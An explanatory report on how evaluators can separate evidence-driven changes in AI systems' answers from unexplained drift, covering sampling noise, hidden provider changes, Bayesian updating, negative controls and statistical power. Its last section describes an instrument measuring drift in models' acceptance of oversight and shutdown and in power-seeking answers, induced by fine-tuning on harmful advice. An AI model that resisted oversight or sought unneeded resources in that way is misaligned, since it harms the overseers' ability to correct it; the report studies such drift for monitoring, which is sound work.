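# How to Tell Justified Updating from Unexplained Drift in AI Systems' Answers

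## What can make an AI system's answer change?

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Companies build chatbots and search assistants on them, and people ask these products questions of fact and judgement, such as whether a treatment works, how an election will go, or what a policy is likely to do. Researchers who ask a product the same question week after week find that its answers change, sometimes a little and sometimes abruptly. Answers should change when the facts do, so change is not a fault in itself, but it is difficult to tell whether new evidence or something else caused it.

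In a hypothetical case, an evaluator (a person who tests AI systems) asks a search-enabled assistant every month for the probability that a certain drug lowers deaths after heart surgery. The assistant answers 30% in March and 80% in April. In between, a journal publishes a trial of the drug, and the company behind the assistant updates the model. Either event could have caused the rise, as could several unannounced changes.

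### One question, a spread of answers

The assistant has no stored figure for the drug. For each next token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives this step, called sampling, as the ordinary reason ChatGPT answers the same question in different ways. Early draws affect later ones, so a reply that opens with "Evidence is limited" will probably end at a lower figure than one that opens with "Several trials". The system therefore produces a distribution of answers. If an evaluator asked ten times on one March morning, the system might answer 30% six times, 40% three times and 15% once. An evaluator who asked only once would record one of those figures by chance.

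"Belief" here means the probability or position a system expresses across repeated and reworded questions, with no claim about inner experience. Whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense is disputed, but this usage has some experimental support. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave a range of models 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases in each of three fields, including screening patients for kidney disease. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred one hidden number per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, this number ranked the cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time. It did much worse for weaker models, so the word "belief" fits them less well.

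### What the distribution depends on

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set in training and turn a question into probabilities. A provider, the company that offers the model, changes them when it ships a new version. Everyone else has to rely on the model name and release notes to learn of the change. Many companies publish such notes, partly because researchers had found ChatGPT's performance shifting in 2023, according to Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*. But the notes do not explain every shift. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) followed six models without internet access, so fresh news could not have changed their answers. GPT-4o's answers moved abruptly to a new level at the start of October, just as OpenAI replaced the May version under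 that name with the August one. Several Claude and GPT models had also shifted on the same day, 3 September, and no known update explains that. Evaluators cannot count on being able to check an old version, because providers withdraw them. OpenAI regularly retires older models, according to its *Deprecations* page.

The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that an operator places before every user message, and users mostly cannot read it. Sometimes the operator announces an edit, as when OpenAI's *Model release notes* recorded a change on 22 January 2026 that made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Sometimes the operator discloses an edit only later. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that the company added a line on 16 April 2026 to cap the length of its programming assistant's replies. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, but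 a broader set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the line four days after adding it.

The system prompt can also change without anyone editing it, because many products insert the current date. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) gave nine models questions whose answers do not depend on time and varied only that date. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests differed by up to 6 percentage points between a model's best and worst dates in 2024, and no date was good for all models. If someone asks one of these products the same question about a drug every month, the prompt contains a different date each time.

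Sampling settings affect how a model's next token is chosen. The best known is temperature, which controls how likely the software is to pick a token other than the most likely one; at temperature 0, it always picks the most likely. Developers who use a model through its API, the interface for other programs, can often choose the temperature, but people typing into a chat window cannot. Even developers cannot always control it. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, Suzuki (2026) sent identical requests to fourteen commercial deployments. Eight rejected temperature 0, and Google's four accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Providers also set a default for how long a model reasons before it answers. Anthropic lowered this default in its programming assistant in March 2026 and told users in a dialog box. Most kept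 the new default, and users later complained that the product felt less intelligent.

The serving software, which runs the model on the provider's machines, can also change an answer, though less obviously. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of addition. Other people's requests can therefore change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, even at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines explains. Suzuki tested this on Gemma 4 31B, a model whose weights anyone can download, with 70 requests to judge whether a medical device's documents met a requirement. With software that made the sums independent of the batch, all 350 outputs matched an earlier run byte for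 byte. With that feature off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 requests and the verdict on 5. Only the party running the servers can see how requests were batched and whether the feature was on.

From outside, these provider-side causes are hard to tell apart. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026), five chatbot configurations scored the same policies twice a day for 30 days. On five days in one week of September 2026, Claude Opus 5 gave scores closer to zero, with lower confidence, before returning to its usual levels. Its published system prompt and self-reported knowledge cutoff had not changed, and Vasilyev could not find the cause.

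An answer can also change because of retrieval, the fetching of outside documents that the model reads before it answers. Pages appear and disappear, and a search engine can reorder the same pages overnight. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) isolates this cause by changing the document collection while keeping the model's weights fixed. Users may see the links an assistant cites, but not necessarily everything it fetched. Retrieval is also the main way a trial published last week reaches the assistant, so a change that comes through search may be a justified response to new evidence or may reflect only a reordering of the results.

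Conversation history works much like retrieval, except that the material comes from the user. Earlier messages remain in the model's input, and memory features carry details from one chat into the next. OpenAI's *What to expect when models change* tells users that earlier conversations, including background and preferences, can carry over to newer models. Users can usually read their past chats but may not know which parts the software has included in the input for a given answer, which is one reason personalised services are hard to audit. Evaluators can limit the problem by opening a new temporary chat each time they ask a question, as Vasilyev did.

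The wording of the question is the only cause that the asker controls and sees completely. It includes the order in which items are listed. Vasilyev shuffled the list of policies each day, and the new order is the most likely reason that, on a scale from −5 to +5, scores from consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than two sets from the same day.

An answer's score depends on the grader, the person or model that turns a statement such as the drug "now looks fairly promising" into a number or a category. A model in this role is often called an LLM judge. A stricter grader gives the same answers lower scores. The evaluator who runs the grading can see a change in the instructions, but the grader is often itself a hosted model that its provider can update without notice, as Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted*.

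A snapshot is a record of the model, instructions, settings and accessible documents at one moment, and hardly anyone can take a complete one. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, cites a finding that developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information. Outsiders have less information than they do. *Ask Again* (2026) collected tens of thousands of answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Nearly all the ChatGPT and Gemini records included a model label, but none of the Perplexity records did. The label differed between repeats of the same question in 101 of 1,200 sets.

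### Justified updates and drift

A justified update is a change in an answer that new evidence causes and that is proportionate to the strength of that evidence when the system received it. Drift is a change beyond random variation that no new evidence accounts for. Usage varies, and Vasilyev, for example, applies "drift" to any difference between days, whatever its source. Under the narrower definition, drift can still improve an answer. If a model update replaces a badly calibrated 30% with a sound 80%, the change is drift if no new evidence about the drug came in.

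Some changes fit neither definition. An assistant that becomes nearly certain after reading one small trial has responded to evidence, but more strongly than the evidence warrants.

Evaluators look for both by asking the full set of questions in repeated rounds, called waves. For example, the March round is one wave and the April round is the next.

### Why two answers cannot settle the drug case

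If we ignore chance and hidden causes, only the trial and the model update could have changed the answer. Each was either present or absent, so there are four possible situations, and the evaluator has seen two of them.

| | Trial not available | Trial available |
|---|---|---|
| March model | 30% (seen) | not seen |
| April model | not seen | 80% (seen) |

If the March model would have answered 80% with the trial's results, and the April model 30% without them, the trial caused the whole change. If those two figures are swapped, the model update caused it, and the assistant would have answered 80% in April even if the trial had never taken place. If both figures are 55%, each cause alone would have raised the answer by 25 points. If both are 30%, neither cause could have changed the answer without the other, perhaps because only the new model interprets the trial's results correctly. All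 four cases fit the recorded answers of 30% in March and 80% in April equally well. A link to the trial in the April reply would show that the assistant had found the trial, but not how many of the 50 points were due to it.

The list of possible explanations is longer once the other causes are included. Each figure may have been an unrepresentative sample from a wide range of possible answers. The operator may have told the assistant to give firmer numbers. The search engine may have given a higher ranking to an old, favourable review that was already online in March.

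To narrow this down, the evaluator needs to ask other questions in each wave. The drug question is an exposed question, one whose answer the new evidence could reasonably change. The evaluator also asks a control question, whose answer the new evidence should not change, to reveal other causes of change. Experimental scientists and epidemiologists call this a negative control. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, set out two conditions for one, following an earlier definition by Lipsitch and colleagues. The event under study must not affect it, and the suspected sources of error must be able to affect it in the same way as the thing being measured. A question about a migraine drug, in the same format and with no new research behind it, could meet both. If the assistant's figure for the migraine drug also jumps in April, the heart trial is a poor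 explanation for that jump, and the model update or some other shared cause is a more likely one. A question about the capital of France meets only the first condition, because an update that raises every medical estimate would not change its answer.

An anchor item is one that evaluators keep identical across waves so that they can place scores from different waves on one scale. The term comes from educational testing, where a National Academies glossary defines an anchor test as a common set of items given with two or more different tests to equate their scores. If the assistant replies in prose, the evaluator can keep its March reply and have the April grader score it again. If a reply that scored 30 in March now scores 45, the grader's scale has changed, and part of the apparent rise in the assistant's scores comes from the change in grading. Li builds an anchor set from fixed items whose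 human-assigned scores never change.

A control question tests for rival causes, while an anchor item keeps the scale fixed. The stored March reply is only an anchor item, because the assistant gives no new answer. The migraine question can serve as both if the evaluator repeats it word for word in every wave.

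## When does evidence justify a changed answer?

To decide whether the trial justifies the assistant's move from 30% to 80%, an evaluator needs to know how much the trial should have changed the assistant's confidence. The evaluator can calculate this with Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for updating confidence given new evidence.

### How far the trial should move the answer

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 30% puts the odds that the drug lowers deaths at 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. These are the prior odds, the odds before the evidence arrives. The evidence then enters through likelihoods. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the degree to which it predicts the data, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*. Suppose a drug that works would produce a trial result this favourable 60% of the time, and a useless drug would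 produce one 10% of the time. The result is then six times likelier if the drug works, and six is the likelihood ratio. As Arbital's *Bayes' rule* puts it, prior odds times likelihood ratio yield posterior odds:

3/7 × 6 = 18/7

Odds of 18 to 7 mean 18 chances in 25, or 72%. The assistant was right to raise its estimate, but 80% was too high. To justify going from 30% to 80%, it would have needed a result about 9.3 times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't.

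The same calculation can be done by counting drugs. Of 1,000 drugs like this one, 300 work and 700 do not. A result this favourable turns up for 180 of the drugs that work and 70 of those that do not. The result rules out the other 750 drugs, and 180 of the remaining 250 work, which is 72% again. Philosophers call this procedure conditionalization. It rules out whatever the evidence excludes and keeps the proportions among what is left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, most Bayesians regard it as one of two core rules. The other is that a person's probabilities must fit together, so that "works" and "does not work" add up to 100%.

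### Judging by the evidence at the time

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) judge a change in a language model's answer by the support available when the model answers, rather than by whether the new answer turns out to be right. They do so because credible evidence can point to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true.

Suppose the assistant reads the heart drug trial and moves to 72%, and over the next year three much larger trials find that the drug does nothing. The drug was one of the 70 useless ones with a lucky result. The assistant moved away from the truth, but it was still right to move, because it had no evidence in April that the result was luck. Now suppose there is no trial, but a user remarks that the drug obviously works and the assistant moves to 95%. If the drug later proves effective, 95% will look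 more accurate than 72%. But people make such remarks about useless drugs nearly as often as about good ones, so the remark justified almost no change.

Many outcomes are more informative than one. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) compares language models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner and notes that a model that puts all its confidence in one hypothesis after a single experiment may be right by luck and beat the ideal reasoner on that run. Over many runs, such a model will sometimes rule out the true hypothesis, and the ideal reasoner will do better on average. Many questions also have no outcome to wait for. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* considers requiring that changes of belief go "towards the truth" but finds this hard to put into practice outside fields like mathematics, for example in philosophy.

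Evidence can justify a changed answer only if the system received it before the change, and the system may receive it later than its publication date. If a journal publishes a trial on 2 April and the assistant's search tool first fetches it on 20 April, the trial cannot justify a change on 10 April.

### Four marks of a justified change

An evaluator can use Bayes' rule to check separately whether the change in an answer has the right direction, size, and scope, and whether it reverses when the evidence is withdrawn.

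An assistant's confidence in a claim should rise if new evidence has a likelihood ratio above 1, fall if the ratio is below 1, and stay the same if it is 1. The last case matters for assistants that search the web. Ten news stories about one trial add almost no evidence beyond the trial itself, so an assistant that grows more confident with each story is counting the same evidence ten times.

The size of a change is harder to judge, because the same evidence should move different starting answers by different numbers of percentage points. The heart trial should raise an answer of 30% by 42 points, but an answer of 90% by only 8, to 98%. Evaluators can avoid this problem by measuring the factor by which the odds changed. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of that factor. The heart trial justifies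 a change of 7.8 decibans, and the assistant's answer moved by 9.7, about a quarter too much. The opposite error is also common. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared the changes models made with the changes the rule requires. Every model tested moved too little, though larger and more capable models followed the rule more closely.

Scope is about which other answers should change. If evidence changes one belief, it should also change the beliefs that depend on it, by an amount that can be calculated. Suppose the assistant gives the drug a 60% chance of lowering deaths after lung surgery if it lowers them after heart surgery, and a 10% chance if it does not. In March its figure for lung surgery should be 0.30 × 60% + 0.70 × 10%, or 25%. After the trial it should be 0.72 × 60% + 0.28 × 10%, or 46%. An assistant that moves to 72% on heart surgery but stays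 at 25% on lung surgery has not fully accounted for the trial. The link is tightest between a claim and its denial, whose probabilities must add up to 100%. If the assistant raised "works" to 80% and left "does not work" at 70%, anyone betting on those figures would pay $150 for two bets that together return exactly $100. The figure for the migraine drug should not change, because the heart trial's result was equally likely whether or not the migraine drug works.

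Reversal means that when someone withdraws evidence, the answer goes back to whatever the remaining evidence supports. If the journal retracts the trial, and nothing else has come in, the assistant should return to 30%. It should not fall to 10%, because the retraction removes evidence for the drug without adding evidence against it. If a second, independent trial of equal strength had already moved the assistant from 72% to 94%, retracting the first should leave it at 72%, not 30%. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) makes the same point with a simple selection task. The rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if none has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both, so B is still the right choice after B's priority is withdrawn, but models often drop B anyway. The reason for a retraction can also be evidence. If the journal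 retracted the first trial because the investigators made up the data, and the same group ran the second, the assistant should trust the second trial less as well.

Standard conditionalization does not allow for reversal, because it treats evidence as permanently certain once received. Some philosophers therefore reject updating from earlier beliefs altogether. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls time-slice Bayesianism, what one should believe now depends only on the total evidence one has now. This view suits an assistant that does not carry its answers from one chat to the next.

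An evaluator needs all four marks because a change with another cause can easily show one or two of them. A model update that makes every medical estimate more optimistic could raise the heart figure by roughly the right amount. But it is much less likely to also put lung surgery at 46%, leave the migraine drug's estimate unchanged, and have its effect disappear when the evaluator removes the trial from the assistant's reading.

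### Did the world change, or only the evidence?

Some answers change because the facts do. If a regulator approves a drug for heart surgery between March and April, the correct answer to "Has the regulator approved the drug for heart surgery?" changes from no to yes. Other answers change because the evidence does. Whether the drug lowers deaths was settled all along, but new evidence can justify a different answer to that question. An assistant may also answer differently when neither the facts nor the evidence has changed, because of a new model, an edited system prompt or a reordered list of search results.

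*On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992), a chapter by Katsuno and Mendelzon in a book edited by Peter Gärdenfors, separates the first two cases. They call a change an "update" when the world has changed and a "revision" when new information arrives about a world that has not, and they argue that the two need different rules. In this report, a "justified update" can be either. The difference affects how an assistant should treat old evidence. A web page from March that reports no approval was correct when written, but an approval notice from April supersedes it, so averaging the two would be a mistake. An older trial of the drug is still evidence, and the assistant should combine it with the new one, even if the new one is larger and points the other way.

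A change in the world justifies a changed answer only if evidence of it reaches the system. If regulators approve a drug and an assistant without web access keeps saying it is unapproved, the assistant is out of date but has not drifted. If it started saying the drug was approved without any evidence of the approval, that would be drift, and the new answer would be correct only by luck.

A new answer is justified only if the world or the available evidence has changed. Conditionalization implies the same, since evidence that rules nothing out leaves every probability unchanged.

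### Values, doubtful sources and second thoughts

So far the example has supplied the likelihoods, but for questions of value, people may not agree on any. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes evidence-driven revision from drift in the beliefs of a chatbot's users rather than the model's. It treats evidence as verifiable for health and product preferences but not for politics or personal values. Nobody can say how much more likely a given observation would be if a year of life at 20 were worth more than a year at 80.

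But many value questions have factual parts, which the evaluator can ask about separately. Whether a health service should pay for the drug depends partly on how many lives it saves and what it costs. News that the price has doubled should not increase the assistant's support for paying. If the assistant's recommendation flips while its estimates of benefit and cost stay the same, evidence about the drug doesn't explain the change. A new moral argument that the assistant reads in April is harder to assess, because it is a reason but not an observation with a likelihood. People on both sides may still agree on which answer the argument supports. The evaluator can then check whether the assistant moved toward that answer, but not whether it moved by the right amount.

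Doubts about a source are easier to handle, because reliability is part of the likelihood. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the general formula. If a source can only answer yes or no and is right with probability *r*, it is *r*/(1 − *r*) times likelier to say yes when the true answer is yes than when it is no. If a website reports that the drug works, someone who starts at 30% and thinks the site is right 90% of the time should multiply the odds by 9 and move to 79%. Someone who thinks it is right 60% of the time should multiply by 1.5 and move to 39%. Both should raise their estimate, but the results differ by 40 points. If the site is right less than half the time, its report should lower the estimate. An evaluator who wants to test the size of an update therefore has to state the assumed reliability. Experimenters sometimes write it into the prompt, as Shapira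 and colleagues did with a source's past accuracy.

New information about a source is also evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who sees a reddish jelly bean, grows confident that it is red, and then learns that the lighting is tricky. Her confidence should drop, even though she hasn't seen another bean. Similarly, if an assistant learns that investigators chose a trial's main outcome after seeing the data, it should lower its confidence in the result, even without a new trial.

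The remaining case is a model that reaches a better answer by thinking longer about the information it already had. The standard human example is Einstein, who became more confident in general relativity in 1915 after working out that it implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit. He was surely right to, but astronomers had known of the oddity for at least fifty years, and conditionalization allows no change in confidence without new data. The usual defence is that he learned a new fact, that the theory implies the old observation. Critics reply that the Bayesian framework assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical truth, so it cannot represent learning one.

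This matters in practice for language models because providers change how long a model reasons before it answers. Filbry and colleagues found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning and did far better on the task with reasoning and the ability to run code. If a provider turns reasoning up in April, the assistant may read the same old studies more accurately and move from a poor 30% to a sound 50%. That is still drift, even though the answer improved. Counting better reasoning as evidence would make the category useless, because a company could describe almost any model update as better reasoning. The evaluator can still record the improvement separately, and can test whether the reasoning caused it by giving the written argument to the March version, if it is still available. If the old version also moves to about 50%, the argument probably caused the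 change.

### Is the standard too demanding, or the prior arbitrary?

Critics of Bayesian epistemology object that nobody can meet its standard, which requires exact probabilities, perfect consistency among them, and knowledge of every logical truth. One reply is that an ideal can guide people who will never reach it. An evaluator needs even less than that, because a standard nobody fully meets can still be used to measure how far an answer falls short. The inputs don't have to be exact either. If experts put the trial's likelihood ratio between 4 and 9, the assistant should end up between 63% and 79%, so 80% is still slightly too high. Current models can also meet the standard in some settings where people would struggle. Filbry and colleagues built a game about invented proteins in which all the probabilities are known, and reasoning models computed the exact answers in its simpler version.

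The complaint about priors is more serious. Bayes' rule specifies how to update a prior but not which prior to start with, and Bayesians disagree about which priors are allowed. Some accept any set of probabilities that are consistent with one another. Others also require the probabilities to be spread evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason for an uneven spread. The choice of prior matters in the drug case because the assistant did not answer 30% every time in the March example, and each different starting answer gives a different probability after a trial with a ratio of 6.

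| March answer | Justified April answer |
|---|---|
| 15% | 51% |
| 30% | 72% |
| 40% | 80% |

Someone who started at 40% would be exactly right to answer 80%.

Evaluators have chosen the prior in several ways. Filbry and colleagues give the model and the ideal reasoner the same prior, which works in a constructed task but not for a deployed assistant with views of its own. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models' tendency to agree with users, takes the prior from the model. It asks the model for the probability of a claim, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false, and the probability of the claim given the evidence, then checks whether the last figure follows from the others. The evaluator no longer has to choose a prior arbitrarily, but a model with odd views can still pass. For example, an assistant that considered the heart trial's result 9.3 times as likely if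 the drug works as if it doesn't would pass with its 80% estimate.

Evaluators can instead test what does not depend on the prior. If a result is more likely when the drug works than when it doesn't, the answer should rise from any starting point strictly between 0 and 100%. Evaluators only have to agree on which side the result favours, as they could in the scientific-evidence study, which sorted results into supporting, refuting and inconclusive. On average, every model moved up on supporting results and down on refuting ones, though the size of the shift varied considerably between models. Evaluators can test scope in the same way, because people with very different views of the heart drug can agree that its trial has no bearing on migraine.

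Evaluators can also roughly test the size of a change, without knowing the correct answer, by checking whether stronger evidence moves the model further. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) had a model estimate a patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours, then added subtle, moderate or strong signs that the patient's breathing was improving. The estimate fell by an average of 12, 19 and 26 points respectively, and neutral or repeated information changed it little. However, roughly one in ten individual estimates failed to fall when the patient improved.

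People can disagree about which side the evidence favours. After seeing a hundred black ravens and no others, most people would be more confident that the next raven will be black, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that some consistent priors lead to less confidence. Drug trials seldom cause that sort of dispute. Tests of direction and scope cannot distinguish 72% from 80%. To do that, an evaluator has to know whether the assistant's position in March was really 30%, which a single answer cannot establish.

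## How much do answers vary when nothing has changed?

The noise floor is how often answers to the same question differ when nothing in the system has changed. In March, the assistant answered 30% six times in ten, 40% three times in ten, and 15% one time in ten. Two answers drawn at random from that mix differ 54% of the time, so an evaluator who asked once in March and once in April would learn very little from getting two different figures.

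A rate of change means little unless it is compared with how often an unchanged system gives a different answer when asked again. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same 500 counting problems, and 67.6% of the final answers changed. They also checked how often each version disagreed with itself when asked again. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, gives those rates as 2.8% and 7.0%, so chance can explain only a small part of the 67.6%. If a version had disagreed with itself 60% of the time, the same result would have been weak evidence of any change.

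A disagreement rate doesn't reflect how far apart two answers are. For numerical answers, evaluators therefore also use the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically fall from their average.

### Why temperature 0 does not remove the noise

Setting the temperature to 0 or fixing the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, does not remove all the noise. A seed controls only the sampling, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, and the rounding differences that come from batching remain.

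The resulting text can differ considerably. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 replies began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there. With software that made the sums independent of the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. This software was slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, its best version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used serving program. Customers of commercial services usually can't turn on such a mode.

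*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that changing the number or version of the processors can change a model's replies, even at temperature 0. The problem is worse in models that reason before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows. A provider may therefore change a model's answers by moving it to new machines, even if the weights stay the same.

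Even where temperature 0 works, it can mislead. Suppose a model says "yes" to a question 55% of the time at its normal temperature, and an update lowers this to 45%. If the answer is a single token, the model at temperature 0 would switch from always saying "yes" to always saying "no". A fall from 95% to 55% would be hidden, because the model would still always say "yes". Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, unless the aim is to study the model at that temperature. He gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. Temperature 0 removes the variation between repeats but triples the variation between questions, which repeated asking cannot reduce.

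It is better to keep the settings that users get and repeat the question many times. The repeats should be spread over several days, because a test done in one hour on one server may underestimate how much answers vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan found that readings of an unmodified model differed by up to about 3 percentage points between servers. Answers vary further when the assistant searches the web.

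### How much does the wording matter?

Repeating a question word for word measures how much answers vary for that wording only. In *AlienBench* (2026), which scores the novelty of the alien creatures that models describe, Mistral Large 4 averaged 5.16 on the original prompt and 7.97 on one of five rewordings. Each rewording got only ten responses, so some of that gap may be chance. Rewordings can also change the question slightly. One of the five said the creature had "evolved" on its planet, which the model could have taken as a hint.

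Other tests have found much less sensitivity to wording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reworded 262 questions about what to protect first, such as whether to save a watercolour or a dog in a waterproof coat when it starts to rain. Two AI judges had screened out rewordings that failed their checks. Each of four models answered every rewording four times, and none showed a reliable shift in its average choices. But answers to individual questions could shift in opposite directions and cancel out in the average, so this result is less reassuring for someone who has only one question.

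Scoring explains some of the disagreement. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and found that much of their apparent sensitivity to the prompt came from rigid scoring, such as marking a correct answer wrong because the model had used a synonym. When a language model graded the answers instead, scores varied much less across templates.

To measure both kinds of noise for the drug question, the evaluator can write five wordings and ask each one four times. The spread of the four answers within each wording measures the noise from repetition. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the five averages includes the variance due to wording plus a quarter of the variance due to repetition, because each average is taken over four answers. The evaluator subtracts that quarter to isolate the noise from wording.

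### Is a change from 30% to 80% larger than the noise?

Suppose the evaluator asks 20 times in each wave, with a new wording each time, and the answers have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of a wave's average is its typical distance from the average of unlimited askings. To estimate it, we divide the standard deviation by the square root of the number of askings, which gives 10/√20, or about 2.24 points. The difference between the March and April averages then has a standard error of √(2.24² + 2.24²), or about 3.2 points.

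A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. If the average rises from 30% to 80%, the interval for the rise is about 44 to 56 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. If it rises from 30% to 35%, the interval is −1 to 11 points, so there may have been no change. With only one answer per wave, the standard error would be 14 points, and even a 25-point rise could be due to chance.

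Asking the question twenty times is also enough to distinguish 80% from the 72% justified under Bayes' rule. The 72% depends on the March average, so it has an error too. Allowing for the errors in both waves, the assistant overshot by 8 points, with an interval of about 2 to 14. This estimate holds only if everyone accepts the trial's likelihood ratio of 6.

Before starting, the evaluator should work out the smallest change the design could detect. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that the test would detect a real change of that size four times in five. With a 5% threshold for false alarms, the smallest detectable change is 2.8 standard errors, or about 9 points here. To detect a 5-point change, the evaluator would need 63 askings per wave.

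All of this assumes that the 20 answers are independent. They aren't if the evaluator asks the question in five wordings, four times each, because answers to the same wording tend to be similar. Suppose wording contributes a standard deviation of 8 points and repetition contributes 6. Variances add, so the total standard deviation is still 10 (64 + 36 = 100), but the precision now depends on how the evaluator uses the wordings.

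| 20 askings per wave | Standard error of the difference | Smallest change detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A new wording for every asking | 3.2 points | 9 points |
| Five wordings, four askings each, with new wordings in April | 5.4 points | 15 points |
| The same five wordings in both waves, four askings each | 1.9 points | 5 points |

If the April wordings are new, each wave is in effect a sample of only five independent wordings. Reusing the March wordings makes this a paired comparison, in which a wording that pushes the answer up in March also pushes it up in April, so its effect cancels when the evaluator subtracts. The figure of 1.9 assumes that the model update shifts the answers to all five wordings equally, which the evaluator can check by looking at the five differences separately.

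The same reasoning applies to tests with many questions. Statisticians call a group of related answers a cluster, and treating answers within a cluster as independent makes a result look more precise than it is. Miller recalculated the standard error for a reading test with roughly 16 questions per passage, and it tripled when he treated each passage as a cluster. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these calculations, warns that a model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

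*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that paired comparisons and repeated attempts make smaller differences between models detectable. On a set of 164 programming problems of which a model solves about half, two models' scores must differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the analyst ignores which problems each one solved. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many attempts at each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

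Wang separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise in the choice of questions. Someone who cares only about the heart drug can ignore the second kind. But someone who wants to say that the assistant has become more optimistic about drugs in general needs to ask about more drugs, because repeating the same few questions doesn't reduce the noise that comes from choosing them.

### When can an evaluator say that nothing changed?

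A confidence interval that includes zero does not show that an answer stayed the same, since the test may have been too weak to detect a change. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, September 2026) uses a stricter rule. The evaluator chooses the smallest change that would matter, then calls the two versions equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that distance of zero. The interval is 90% because the rule consists of two tests, one for a rise and one for a fall, each with a 5% error rate.

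Suppose the figure for the migraine drug rises by 1 point with a standard error of 3.2. The 90% interval for the change runs from −4 to 6 points, so the evaluator can rule out a change of more than about 6 points. If a 5-point change would matter, the result is inconclusive.

### Kaplan's instrument for measuring drift

In October 2026 Kaplan adapted this method to changes in what he calls a model's disposition, such as whether it accepts being shut down. He defines drift as a fall in the share of answers that count as "aligned", and he caused it by further training on bad advice. Such training gives no good reason for answers to become more power-seeking, so the change is also drift in the sense used here.

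Kaplan tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which does not. He wrote 30 questions about self-interest, which test whether a model turns down resources or access that its task does not require, and 30 about accepting human oversight. Another model worded each of these questions six ways. He also used 35 harmful requests from a public test, each in one wording. A language model sorted the replies into categories.

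Every version of each model answered every question twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets. The true difference between two samples of one model is zero, whatever the grader's biases, so this null test shows how much apparent drift is noise. Across 40 versions, the two sets of self-interest answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for 2 of the 40, the number expected by chance. The grader gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it rescored a reply, and it accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability. Most of the noise came from the models, so adding questions would improve precision much more than finding a better grader.

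A test that finds no change in an unchanged model could still miss real changes. Kaplan therefore trained the models further on 6,000 medical answers and varied the share that were subtly harmful, which he calls the dose, from none to all. He compared each version with one trained only on correct answers, because further training can change a model even when the answers are correct. After training on correct answers alone, Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 points.

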